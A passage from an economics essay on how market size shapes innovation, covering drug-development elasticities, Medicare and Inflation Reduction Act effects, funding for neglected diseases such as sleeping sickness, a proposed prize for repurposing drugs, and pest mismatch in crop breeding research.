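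Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. Acemoglu and Linn study approvals from 1970 to 2000, whereas Dubois and colleagues study drugs patented from 1977 to 2007, a later period when trials cost more and good ideas may have been harder to find. Dubois and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each difference in method matters. But they object that an elasticity of 4 would mean each additional drug costs less to develop than the one before, which doesn't fit the industry they describe. This objection assumes that all the drugs in a class share its revenue, so it is weaker if a better drug takes over the whole market, as in Acemoglu and Linn's model.

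The two papers' estimates are much closer in dollar terms. Acemoglu and Linn roughly calculate that a 2.5 percent larger market adds about $1.5 billion in sales over 15 years and one non-generic drug. The comparison is loose because only a fifth of their non-generic drugs contained a new active ingredient.

For forecasting what people will actually spend, 0.23 is a better starting point than 4, but it may still be too low. Most of the earlier studies that Dubois and colleagues review found values near 0.5, as did Agarwal and Gaule across diseases, and the converted Acemoglu and Linn result suggests about 1.

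### When insurance creates customers

Governments can enlarge a drug market much faster than ageing can. Amy Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines against six infectious diseases more profitable:

- In 1986, the government set up a fund to insure manufacturers against lawsuits over vaccines for diseases such as polio and measles.
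- In 1991, the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants.
- In 1993, Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination.

The hepatitis recommendation created millions of customers, while the lawsuit fund mainly made it less risky to sell to existing ones. Companies started significantly more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases these policies covered. Dubois and colleagues put Finkelstein's estimate at 2.75 percent more vaccines for each 1 percent of extra revenue. Trials are an early step, though, and many never lead to a product.

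A larger test came with Medicare Part D, which has subsidised prescription drugs since 2006 for Medicare's members, many of whom previously had no drug insurance. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood compared types of drugs that Medicare members use heavily with types they use less. Dubois and colleagues report the result as a 2.8 percent increase in early-stage clinical trials for a 1 percent increase in market size. Part of that increase may have occurred because the companies with the most to gain in future also earned more straight away and could pay for more trials.

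Dubois and colleagues suggest that the number of trials may respond more strongly to market size than the number of finished drugs does, because the extra trials are less promising. If so, the Part D result is consistent with a much lower elasticity for new drugs.

Insurance affects drug research only if it changes spending on drugs. Medicare generally did not cover drugs taken at home when it began in 1965, but Frank Lichtenberg reported that new drugs shifted towards the needs of the elderly after it was introduced. In *Did Medicare Induce Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (2006), Acemoglu, Cutler, Finkelstein and Linn found no such shift, and no sign that Medicare had raised older people's spending on drugs.

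An insurer can also demand lower prices and still enlarge the market. If a drug's price falls by half but three times as many patients get it, its maker's revenue rises by 50 percent. China's government negotiates large price cuts on innovative drugs in return for adding them to public insurance. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared trials of such drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect, for the same group of diseases. The policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year, and the effect was stronger for more novel treatments.

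Public insurance can therefore influence research, and it would matter more if wages fell, because it lets a patient with no income count as a customer, provided that the government can still raise the money. However, it is an expensive way to get new drugs. With an elasticity of 0.23, doubling what an insurer and its patients spend brings only 17 percent more new drugs. Most of the extra money pays for treatment with existing drugs, which may justify the spending anyway.

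### Medicare price negotiation

Most of these studies measure what happens when a market grows. The nearest test of a shrinking market is the Inflation Reduction Act, which became law in August 2022. When Congress created Part D, it barred the government from negotiating drug prices. So-Yeon Kang, a health policy researcher at Georgetown University, explained on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* that companies had feared the new coverage would lead to European-style price controls. The 2022 law partly lifted the ban on negotiation.

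Medicare can now negotiate prices for some of the drugs on which it spends the most. It can select small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, 7 years after approval, and biologics, which come from living cells, after 11. The negotiated price takes effect two years later. ISPOR's *The Inflation Reduction Act and Medicare Drug Pricing* cites an official estimate that the first round of prices, for 2026, would have saved $6 billion, or 22 percent, if they had applied in 2023. A second round of prices, which takes effect in January 2027, covers 15 drugs, including the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. It would cut net spending on these drugs by 44 percent, according to KFF's *Understanding the Trump Administration's Negotiated Drug Prices for Medicare* (2025).

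Forecasts of how many new drugs will be lost vary widely. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected about two fewer new drugs in the first decade, five in the second and eight in the third. *Models attempting to quantify the relationship between drug development and financial return* cites an estimate of 139 lost drugs in ten years.

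The first round was too small to show much about the effect on total research. The $6 billion it saved is about 0.8 percent of the 2024 sales of the large companies in one study, which were $745 billion. Losing that much revenue would mean 0.2 percent fewer new drugs at an elasticity of 0.23, and 3 percent fewer at an elasticity of 4. Normal variation from year to year would hide either effect. Later rounds will reduce revenue more, and companies planning a drug today have to expect that. But the law also adds to demand by capping what Medicare members pay for drugs at $2,000 a year and for insulin at $35 a month, and by making a number of vaccines free.

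*Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions* (Frank and Graham, 2025) compares large drug companies that depended heavily on Medicare sales before the law with others that depended on them less. Research spending grew by about 0.7 percent more for each extra percentage point of revenue that came from Medicare, the opposite of what we would expect if the law had discouraged research. Research as a share of revenue also rose more at the more dependent companies, though that difference could be due to chance.

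Frank and Graham suggest that companies may expect the extra demand to outweigh the price cuts. Lower prices for old drugs may also make it more attractive to replace them with new ones. Their comparison would miss a cut that all companies made equally, and their data end in December 2024, before any negotiated price was in force. Industry totals do not show a general cut either. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* found that research spending and investment in biotechnology were both higher in the six quarters after the law than in the six before.

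Research on further uses for existing drugs is more likely to shrink. Companies often test a cancer drug on one type of cancer and later on others, and the later approvals may come just as price negotiation begins. According to *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act*, 46 percent of the further uses of recent small-molecule cancer drugs won approval seven or more years after the drug's first approval.

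The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research body that the drug industry supports, reports a steep fall in such research in *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026). It found that companies started 144 trials of approved drugs a month before the law and 92 a month after it, a drop of 37 percent. But government-funded trials, which NPC expected the law not to affect, also fell, by 28 percent. If company trials had fallen only that much, there would have been about 103 a month. The actual figure of 92 is about 11 percent lower, so the law might explain a drop closer to 11 percent than 37.

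Some of the shared decline may come from how NPC chose its trials, because it counted only trials of drugs approved by March 2026. A drug tested in a 2015 trial had a decade to win approval, while one tested in a similar 2024 trial had about two years. The sample would therefore include fewer recent trials of both kinds even if the true number had not changed. NPC's implicit answer is that company trials dropped abruptly when the law passed and then kept falling faster than before, while government trials showed no such break.

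Its comparison of two types of cancer drug is more persuasive, because the thinning should affect both. Company trials of small-molecule cancer drugs fell by 41 percent and those of biologics by 36 percent. After allowing for the trend in biologics, NPC attributes a loss of 3.4 small-molecule trials a month to those drugs facing negotiation earlier.

Kang's study of company-sponsored trials from 2015 to 2024 suggests how these findings fit together. The number of new trials held steady across the industry. Companies with drugs in negotiation started fewer, and Kang told Health Affairs that other companies filled the gap. This looks like directed technical change on a small scale, since research moved away from the firms and products that lost revenue.

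This is only mildly reassuring about a future in which machines buy most things. The American drug market barely shrank, and companies stepped in because medicine as a whole was still profitable. If the markets that serve people shrank together relative to the rest of the economy, the replacement research might be in chips or power supply instead.

### Richer customers and new groceries

Outside medicine, spending also influences which new products companies develop. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Xavier Jaravel (2019) analysed data on the products that American shops sold from 2004 to 2015. As inequality rose, spending by high-income households grew faster, and manufacturers introduced more new products in the categories those households favoured. The new products also increased competition, which held down the prices of existing ones. After adjusting for quality, inflation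 was about 0.65 percentage points a year lower for high-income households than for low-income ones. Over 11 years, this created a gap of about 7 percent in what the same money would buy.

To check that spending drove innovation and not the reverse, Jaravel used population shifts that changed demand for reasons unrelated to the manufacturers, much as Acemoglu and Linn had. Categories whose demand grew because of these shifts gained more new products, and their relative prices fell.

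If wealth concentrates further, consumer research would probably shift further towards the wealthy, even if human spending remained a large part of the economy. This would compound the gains of rich households, because they would have more money and the prices of what they like to buy would also fall faster.

Medicine offers some protection, because rich and poor people share many diseases and a drug developed for wealthy patients may later reach everyone as a cheap generic. That helps little with illnesses the wealthy rarely get. Jaravel's result comes from groceries, which are a mass market, so it may not hold for a handful of billionaires, who are too few to support many new products.

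### From drug counts to health

These studies all count drugs, trials or research spending, not health. Dubois and colleagues warn that the first drug for a disease may do far more good than a later one that differs just enough to earn a patent. Sales do not reliably show which drugs are valuable, because most patients are insured and do not pay the full price. If a smaller market mainly eliminates later imitations, the loss of health may be modest. But companies drop the projects that look least profitable, and those may include valuable drugs. Counts of new drugs also miss cancelled trials that would have found new uses for old drugs.

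Applying the estimates to a very different economy is even riskier. If the market for medicines halved, the number of new drugs would fall by 15 percent with an elasticity of 0.23, 50 percent with an elasticity of 1, and 94 percent with an elasticity of 4. None of the studies here examined a market that shrank by nearly that much. Acemoglu and Linn relied on gradual ageing, and the first Medicare negotiations reduced the large companies' sales by less than 1 percent.

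The smallest markets may get no research. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a new drug has to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to cover its costs, and for many diseases of poor countries, patients and their insurers together would pay less than that.

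## Neglected diseases

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies in Africa, shows how far a market can fall short of what a drug company needs. Dubois and colleagues' lower break-even figure, $1.6 billion, works out at about $130 million a year for 20 years. At the disease's peak in 1998, health services reported nearly 40,000 cases, so a new drug would have had to earn more than $3,000 per patient, which was many years' income for most patients. Health services now report fewer than 1,000 cases a year, so the drug would have to earn over $130,000 per patient.

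Health agencies call illnesses like this poverty-related and neglected diseases. *A Prize for Repurposing Drugs for Neglected Diseases*, a 2026 proposal from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, uses the term for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and 21 neglected tropical diseases, which together affect more than a billion people. *Smart Decisions*, Impact Global Health's 2025 report on the yearly G-FINDER funding survey, uses a different list, which includes snakebite and rheumatic fever but leaves out most research that has a paying market in rich countries, such as new HIV pills for American patients.

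### How large is the gap?

Campaigners have long said that only 10 percent of health research money goes to the diseases that cause 90 percent of the world's ill health. The claim goes back to 1990, when the Commission on Health Research for Development, an international panel, estimated that about 5 percent of the world's health research spending went to the problems of developing countries. Those countries bore 93 percent of the burden of preventable early death. The Global Forum for Health Research later popularised a rounder version, the "10/90 gap".

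The 10/90 slogan conflates where people live with which diseases they have. People in developing countries also die of heart attacks, strokes and cancer, so research on those diseases can help them. Taken literally, 10/90 means that research spending per unit of ill health is 81 times higher for the favoured diseases than for the rest. A better-founded comparison gives a smaller gap. Røttingen and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2013 that neglected diseases received about 1 percent of health research spending. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria alone cause about 5 percent of the world's ill health, so neglected diseases get at most a fifth of what they would if spending were proportional to ill health.

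Ill health is measured here in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The Center for Global Development finds that cancer and Alzheimer's disease receive many times more research money per DALY than HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, dengue and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Its figures come from different years, and it warns that its spending data for cancer and Alzheimer's are incomplete. Most of the missing spending is on those two diseases, so the true gap is probably wider.

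The table below uses public figures to make a rough version of the comparison. Spending on the first three diseases is calculated from the yearly changes that Impact Global Health reports for 2023, and the DALYs are rounded estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study.

| | Research money per year | DALYs per year | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | $730 million, all funders | 55 million | 13 |
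| Tuberculosis | $840 million, all funders | 47 million | 18 |
| HIV/AIDS | $1.3 billion, all funders | 40 million | 32 |
| Cancer | $7.2 billion, US National Cancer Institute only | 270 million | 27 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | $3.8 billion, US National Institutes of Health only | 36 million | 105 |

One American agency spends about twice as much per DALY on cancer as all surveyed funders worldwide spend on malaria. The last two rows leave out spending by drug companies. The first three rows are also uncertain. For example, Treatment Action Group, an American HIV and tuberculosis campaign group, counted $1.2 billion of tuberculosis research in 2023, which would raise the tuberculosis row to about $26 per DALY.

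HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are also the best-funded neglected diseases, receiving 80 percent of disease-specific funding in 2023. Funding for yaws, which causes skin ulcers, was close to zero, and trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received none. An earlier G-FINDER survey found record overall funding in 2018, but DNDi, a non-profit drug developer, pointed out that funding for neglected tropical diseases had fallen by 9 percent since 2009.

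Low spending per DALY doesn't always mean that more research would be worthwhile. Doctors already have an effective antibiotic for trachoma, so delivering it may do more good than looking for another. Similarly, funders cut back on malaria vaccine research partly because some of it had succeeded. But need alone doesn't explain where companies invest. Impact Global Health attributes a rapid rise in companies' dengue drug research to a warming climate, which makes the disease seem "much closer to home".

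### Sleeping sickness and a hair-removal cream

Sleeping sickness is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*. A patient who received it in 2003 recalled that the injection "felt like fire". A less dangerous drug existed, but it made no money, and its manufacturer stopped making it in 1995.

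That drug was eflornithine, which the American company Merrell had developed in the 1970s to treat cancer, with disappointing results. In the 1980s doctors found that it could revive sleeping sickness patients who were already in a coma, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for the disease in 1990. Eflornithine blocks an enzyme that the parasite needs to multiply. Hair follicles use the same enzyme, so a cream containing the drug slows facial hair growth. Bristol-Myers Squibb won US approval for such a cream, Vaniqa, in 2000, when the stock for African patients was running out.

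Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had spent years looking for someone to make the injectable form. The cream gave manufacturers a commercial reason to produce the ingredient again. It also made the shortage embarrassing, since American women could buy the drug for unwanted hair while Africans dying of sleeping sickness could not get it. In 2001 Aventis, which owned the injectable drug, agreed to donate it and two other sleeping sickness drugs for five years. Its successor, Sanofi, has continued the donations.

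Rich customers happened to want the same drug, eflornithine, in a cosmetic cream, but their spending did not pay for the African supply. Charity paid for it, after public pressure. A full course for a 50-kilogram patient took about 280 grams of eflornithine, as much as in nearly 70 tubes of the cream. Cosmetic sales also did not lead to an easier treatment. A patient needed 56 infusions over 14 days, in hospitals that often lacked staff and clean supplies.

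MSF and several public research institutes founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003 to develop better treatments. It is one of about a dozen product development partnerships, non-profits that raise money from governments and charities, then organise research by universities and companies. DNDi and its partners first combined eflornithine with nifurtimox, a pill for another parasitic disease. The combination cut the infusions needed from 56 to 14, and WHO added it to its list of essential medicines in 2009.

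The next drug, fexinidazole, needed no infusions. The German company Hoechst had worked on it and abandoned it, and DNDi found it in 2005 while searching old compounds. Mesu and colleagues tested it on 394 people with late-stage disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2018. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91 percent of patients who took fexinidazole and 98 percent of those who had the infusions. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of this size in exchange for replacing the infusions with ten days of pills. WHO guidelines continued to recommend the infusions for patients with the most severe brain infection.

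A rarer, faster-progressing form of sleeping sickness occurs in eastern and southern Africa. The European Medicines Agency has also given a positive opinion on fexinidazole for this form, after trials in Malawi and Uganda. The drug is the first oral treatment for it, according to The Microbiologist.

Acoziborole reduces treatment of the common form to one dose of tablets. In DNDi's main trial, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea, up to 96 percent of patients were free of the disease after 18 months, MSF South Asia reports. All 208 patients took the drug, so the researchers could compare it only with results from earlier studies. This evidence is weaker than the fexinidazole trial's, but the disease had become so rare that a large comparison would have taken many years. Acoziborole also works in both stages of the disease, which could spare patients the spinal tap that doctors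 used to need before choosing a drug.

In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency gave a positive opinion on acoziborole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, for patients who are at least 12 years old and weigh at least 40 kilograms (Global Health EDCTP3, *EMA issues positive opinion for new treatment against sleeping sickness*, 2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has most of the cases, registered the drug in June. Its development took two decades (Swiss TPH, *Milestone towards eliminating sleeping sickness*, 2026).

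So research on a disease with almost no paying customers produced three better treatments in under 25 years. DNDi has put the cost of fexinidazole at about €55 million, a small fraction of the $800 million to $1 billion that Dubois and colleagues assume for a commercial drug. Part of the difference comes from what each figure counts, because Hoechst had already discovered the compound, Sanofi contributed work, and no investors expected a return. Even so, the comparison suggests that a drug can be produced for much less than the revenue a company would need to develop it.

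### Who pays

For 2023, the G-FINDER survey counted $4.17 billion of research funding, most of it from governments.

| | Funding in 2023 | Share of total | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | about $2.6 billion | 63% | −4% |
| Philanthropy | $929 million | 22% | +16% |
| Companies | about $600 million | 14% | −8% |

The government share was the lowest on record, mostly because of American cuts, and India's record spending fell far short of offsetting them. Increased philanthropy almost made up the shortfall that year. Impact Global Health attributes the increase largely to the Gates Foundation, which provides 83 percent of all philanthropic money for neglected-disease research.

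Funding in 2023 was nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak after inflation. It then fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Together, these falls would leave 2024 funding about $750 million below the peak, but the Center for Global Development puts the gap at more than $1 billion. Revised data or a different adjustment for inflation could explain the difference. Depending on the estimate, funding fell by between about a seventh and a fifth from its peak.

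None of these totals includes the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026. *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US government withdrew almost all its support for this kind of work in low- and middle-income countries. *The State of Global Health Funding* (Think Global Health, 2026) reports that the largest drop in health aid in 2026 came from the United Kingdom, although Japan gave more. The United Kingdom plans to cut its aid budget to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, and Germany plans further cuts to global health funding.

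Product development partnerships were already short of money. Anderson reports that their income for neglected-disease research fell five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024, while Britain raised its grants by 55 percent. DNDi cut its research spending by 23 percent in 2025. PATH, itself a non-profit developer, warns that many drugs and vaccines are reaching the expensive stage of large clinical trials just as donors are cutting funding.

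Cuts to treatment programmes can affect patients much sooner than cuts to research, which take years to do so. In a November 2026 report, the WHO found substantial progress against neglected tropical diseases but called the trends "uneven and fragile" (Cullinan, 2026, *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases*).

### Depending on a few donors

The Gates Foundation gives 83 percent of the philanthropic money for neglected-disease research, which amounts to between a sixth and a fifth of all funding for that research. Treatment Action Group found that the Gates Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health together gave 53 percent of the money for tuberculosis research in 2023. Information about funding also depends on the Gates Foundation, which has paid for the G-FINDER survey from the start, as Our World in Data notes in *Funding for technology* (2026).

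Relying on a few donors is risky because a drug can take 20 years to develop and governments usually budget only one or a few years ahead. A company that loses one customer can look for others, but few other donors could replace a withdrawn American grant. Donors also tend to cut funding at the same time, because recessions, defence budgets and political changes affect several rich countries at once. When funding is cut, the money a partnership has already spent on a half-tested drug may produce nothing.

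Patients have little influence over the choice of projects either. A donor loses nothing by overlooking a disease, unlike a company, which loses sales when it neglects what its customers want. If only a few donors support research on a disease, that research can end when one of them changes strategy.

There are advantages to having a few large donors, who can act quickly, as philanthropy did in 2023, and concentrate money on one promising candidate, such as a tuberculosis vaccine in its final trials. Some officials also think guaranteed funding has made the partnerships complacent. At the World Health Summit in Berlin in 2026, Veronika von Messling, of Germany's research ministry, called them "an amazingly good deal" but told them that being good would no longer ensure financing. The discussion turned to "natural selection" among them. Competition could well eliminate weak projects, but the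 partnerships that survived would be those that fit donors' priorities, which may differ from patients' needs.

Finding new funders will be slow. PATH wants African governments to pay for more research themselves. South Africa, one of the leaders on the continent, allocated about $133 million between 2015 and 2024, and its average annual allocation was about 0.3 percent of global neglected-disease funding. Pizarro (2026), in *Global health is in crisis*, wants to build up research in poorer countries and rejects the idea that international solidarity conflicts with national interests. That view has some support, because about 90 percent of rich countries' spending on global health research goes to institutions at home, according to Devex. Scientists in donor countries therefore have a reason to defend the budget, but poorer countries gain little research capacity from it.

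Neglected diseases are the closest existing parallel to an economy in which most people can no longer pay for what they need. Research on these diseases continued, but its funding came to depend on a few governments and one very wealthy donor, whose giving changed in less time than it takes to develop a drug. If wages collapsed and a few machine owners held most of the wealth, research on common diseases might depend on similar generosity.

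### A prize for new uses of old drugs

Testing an existing medicine against a different disease can be much cheaper than developing a new one. Duke University (2025) estimates that researching and marketing a repurposed drug costs around $300 million, compared with $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for a new drug. Doxycycline, a common antibiotic, also works against river blindness, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The worms depend on bacteria living inside them, and a six-week course of doxycycline kills the bacteria, sterilises the adult females and eventually kills many of the adult worms.

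Patents do little to encourage companies to find new uses for old drugs. Once a drug's original patent has expired, any manufacturer can sell it. A company that proves a new use may be able to patent that use, but pharmacists can still dispense a rival's identical, cheaper pill, so the company would pay for the trial and share the sales with its competitors. Sales for a neglected disease are already small, and donors who buy the drug have an incentive to bargain the price down once someone has shown that it works. US priority review vouchers, which reward companies for developing new drugs for neglected diseases, exclude repurposed ones.

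Grants can pay for the trials, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has invited proposals for this kind of research. But a grant-maker has to choose a team in advance and, in the Center for Global Development's view, tends to favour applicants who already work in the field. A hospital that notices from its records that patients improved unexpectedly, or a company with useful data from an unrelated trial, may never apply.

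The center therefore proposes that philanthropists fund a prize of roughly $30 million to $50 million for each successful match between a drug and a disease. Any organisation could win by showing in a clinical trial that an existing drug improves patients' outcomes. The drug would have to be better than current treatment, for example safer or easier to give in a village clinic, and payment would depend on the expected gain in health. The prize would also have a cost-effectiveness threshold and conditions to make the drug widely available.

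An earlier design from the University of Chicago (2024) would pay a lump sum once WHO included the drug in its treatment guidelines or a recognised regulator approved the new use. This requirement gives donors more assurance that doctors will prescribe the drug. It also makes the winner wait longer to be paid and depend on a committee's decision, which could discourage small organisations.

The proposed sum looks low beside Duke's $300 million. A one-in-four chance of winning $40 million is worth $10 million on average, so a team with those odds should expect to lose money on any trial that costs more. If several teams competed, each would have a smaller chance and would spend less. The prize can therefore work only for cheap trials, such as those that use existing safety data and public hospitals, or for projects already partly funded by a grant. Small non-profits would also need to borrow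 against a prize they might not win, while a grant would give them the money at the start.

Eflornithine, a failed cancer drug, is the kind of discovery this prize is meant to reward. By 1995 doctors already knew that it worked, but patients went without it because nobody would pay a company to keep making it. A prize for the trial would not have prevented this unless its access conditions had also guaranteed production, or someone had promised to buy the drug every year.

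## Crop research aimed at rich countries' pests

Sleeping sickness patients got eflornithine because an American company had been looking for a cancer drug. If accidental benefits like this were common, poor people could rely on research done for others, and it would matter less who paid for it. Economists can test this in farming. Maize is the same plant in Iowa and Kenya, but different insects eat it, so they can check how well seeds bred for one place do in the other.

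### The rootworm and the stalk borer

The corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, used to cost American farmers about $1 billion a year. The maize stalk borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stem, lives in sub-Saharan Africa and destroys an estimated 10 percent of Kenya's maize every year. In *Inappropriate Technology* (2022), the economists Moscona and Sastry use these two insects to introduce the old hypothesis that technology can be "inappropriate", meaning that it suits the rich countries that developed it and works poorly elsewhere.

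A third insect, the European maize borer, attacks crops in both Europe and the United States. *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology* (Acemoglu, 2022) draws on Moscona and Sastry's work to give the number of biotechnology patents related to each of the three insects.

| Pest | Where it is a leading threat | Biotechnology patents |
|---|---|---|
| European maize borer | United States and Europe | 5,007 |
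| Corn rootworm | United States | 327 |
| Maize stalk borer | Sub-Saharan Africa | 5 |

The rootworm has 65 times as many patents as the stalk borer, and the European borer has about a thousand times as many.

African farmers could still benefit from seed designed for rich countries' pests, but only where it also works against their own. Bt maize, the best-known genetically modified maize, makes a protein, found naturally in a soil bacterium, that binds to receptors in an insect's gut and destroys the gut lining. Each version of the protein fits the receptors of only some insects. This spares many harmless species, such as bees, but it also means that seed designed for the rootworm does little against a moth. Resistance to Bt maize is now widespread among stalk borers in South Africa. The imported seed must have given some protection at first, because resistance spreads only where the protein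 has been killing insects.

### Comparing the pests of two countries

Moscona and Sastry wanted to know whether these three insects were typical. They took the ranges and host plants of 4,951 pests and diseases from a reference work for crop scientists, then calculated, for each crop, how far any two countries' pests differ:

$$\text{mismatch} = 1-\frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pests that attack the crop in each country, and $n_{\text{shared}}$ is the number found in both. If one country has 100 maize pests, another has 64, and 40 of them are the same, the mismatch is 1 − 40/80, or 0.5. The mismatch ranges from 0, when the two countries have identical pests, to 1, when they have none in common.

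They also searched the world's biological and chemical farming patents for the scientific name of every pest. A third of the patents named at least one. On average, inventors in a country had 1.7 patents naming each pest found there and 0.1 naming each pest found only abroad. Pests present in the United States appeared in five times as many patents as pests absent from it. American pests also live in many other places, which could explain part of that gap, but there was also a large gap among pests found in only one country. Those found only in the United States averaged 42 patents each, against 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil. The search covered the full description of each invention, so a passing mention counted as much as a new cure, and these numbers measure attention better than useful results.

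Spending is only part of the explanation for this pattern. In Moscona and Sastry's model, breeders also favour local pests because they have test fields, plant samples and experienced colleagues nearby, which make each further discovery easier. American breeders would therefore know more about the rootworm than about the stalk borer even if Kenyan farmers had as much money as American ones. The crop evidence is a better guide to the effects of focusing research on one group's problems than to how much money influenced that focus.

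### Fewer seeds cross the border, and harvests are smaller

Moscona and Sastry tracked the spread of seeds between countries using records of plant variety certificates, each of which gives a breeder exclusive rights to a variety in one country. A variety keeps its name wherever a breeder registers it. For example, a cotton called Sicot 53 appeared in Australia in 1999 and in Brazil in 2003. The records cover about 237,000 varieties of 109 crops in 62 countries, and two-thirds of the varieties first appeared in the United States, Canada or the European Union.

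Countries that exchange few seeds may differ in many ways besides their pests, such as income, law and distance from each other, so Moscona and Sastry compare different crops within the same pair of countries. India's wheat pests are slightly more similar to America's than Brazil's are, but its sugarcane pests are much less similar. If pests matter, India should use more American wheat varieties, relative to American sugarcane varieties, than Brazil does. Wealth and distance can't explain such a difference unless they affect one crop more than another, and the results barely changed when Moscona and Sastry let the effect of distance vary by crop.

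Pest mismatch cut the transfer of varieties by 30 percent for the median crop and pair of countries. The same estimate implies about 70 percent fewer transfers between two countries with no pests in common than between two with identical pests. It uses fewer than 6,000 of about 204,000 combinations of crop, origin and destination, because most crops never move between most pairs of countries. But mismatch also made it less likely that any variety moved at all. Mismatch with the three countries that bred the most varieties of a crop had roughly 30 times the effect of mismatch in general, and mismatch with the remaining countries had no detectable effect.

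When a crop's mismatch with the leading innovators was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between observations), its production was 0.43 standard deviations lower. To check whether crops simply grow badly in places whose pests and climate are unlike America's, Moscona and Sastry adjusted for soil and climate, using an agronomic model of what each place could yield, and for the direct damage each pest does. The effect stayed about the same size. They also repeated the calculation treating each country in the world in turn as the leader. The average effect was near zero for countries that do little breeding, which is hard to explain unless the leaders' research causes the difference. States within India and within Brazil showed a similar pattern.

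The certificate records leave out much of Africa, where many countries do not protect plant varieties. In household surveys from eight African countries, which fill some of the gap, farmers were less likely to use improved seed where mismatch was higher. CGIAR, an international network of public crop research centres, reports an estimate from an early draft that African farmers would use 14 percent more new varieties if research took account of their pests. That gain is modest, so most of the shortfall in African seed use must have other causes, such as the price of fertiliser or the lack of a nearby seller.

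### How much food is lost

Estimates of the global effect depend on a model and have changed between versions of the paper. CGIAR reported in April 2022 that badly matched technology lowered global farm productivity by 41 percent. The November 2022 version raised this to 58 percent and attributed 15 percent of the productivity gap between countries to the mismatch. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) puts that share at 15 to 20 percent, and its abstract no longer gives the global loss. The American Economic Review has conditionally accepted the paper, according to Moscona (2026).

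The estimate for inequality is therefore fairly stable, while the estimate for total output is not. To calculate the global loss, Moscona and Sastry compare the real world with one in which breeders know as much about neglected pests as about American ones, perhaps because donors have paid for the missing research. They call this scenario intentionally extreme. A loss of 58 percent means that productivity in the scenario would be 2.4 times its actual level, and a loss of 41 percent means 1.7 times. Nobody has observed a change close to that size, so the result depends heavily on how the model extrapolates from small differences to very large ones. A change in the model that raises every country's gains together alters the global total a great deal but can leave the gap between countries nearly the same, which is probably why the inequality estimate moved so little.

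The 15 to 20 percent figure is more useful for understanding who benefits from research. That is a large share of the differences between countries for a single cause, but other causes account for at least four-fifths.

### The Green Revolution

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, foundations and governments moved crop research towards poorer countries. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a breeding programme in Mexico in 1943, which grew into CIMMYT, the international centre for maize and wheat. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a similar institute for rice in the Philippines in 1960. From 1971, the World Bank and a group of donor governments paid for these centres and others through CGIAR. The farmers who needed the seeds could not have paid for the research, and a private company would have struggled to charge for wheat that farmers can save and replant.

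Ordinary wheat and rice grew tall when farmers fertilised them and fell over under the weight of the grain. Breeders crossed them with short-stemmed plants that could carry more. A short stem is useful almost anywhere, but the Mexican team also had to breed resistance to rusts, fungal diseases that vary from region to region. Each improvement made the other more valuable, because disease destroys more grain in a high-yielding field. The team grew alternate generations in different parts of Mexico, a method called shuttle breeding, so that plants adapted to one place had to survive in another.

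The most famous gains came in South Asia, where India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Moscona and Sastry found that farmers adopted more of the new varieties, and produced more, where pests resembled those around the breeding centres. CGIAR now acknowledges that the centres started with a small number of high-yielding varieties and distributed them widely, including to countries with unsuitable growing conditions.

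Much of sub-Saharan Africa gained little in this period. The early work concentrated on wheat and rice, while many Africans lived on cassava, sorghum and millet, and few African farmers had the irrigation and fertiliser that the new seeds needed. Pests therefore can't be the whole reason. Even a programme meant for poor countries mainly helped those with crops and farming conditions like those of Mexico or the Philippines.

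The benefits of crop research shifted again after American companies came to dominate plant biotechnology in about 1990. Since then, production has grown more for crops and countries whose pests are more like America's. In *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* (Harvard, 2021), Moscona suggests using this pattern to choose sites for a second Green Revolution. India and Nigeria are the best sites by this measure, because their pests resemble those of many countries that research now neglects. Seeds bred in Nigeria for Nigerian farmers would also help farmers in places that had paid nothing for the research.

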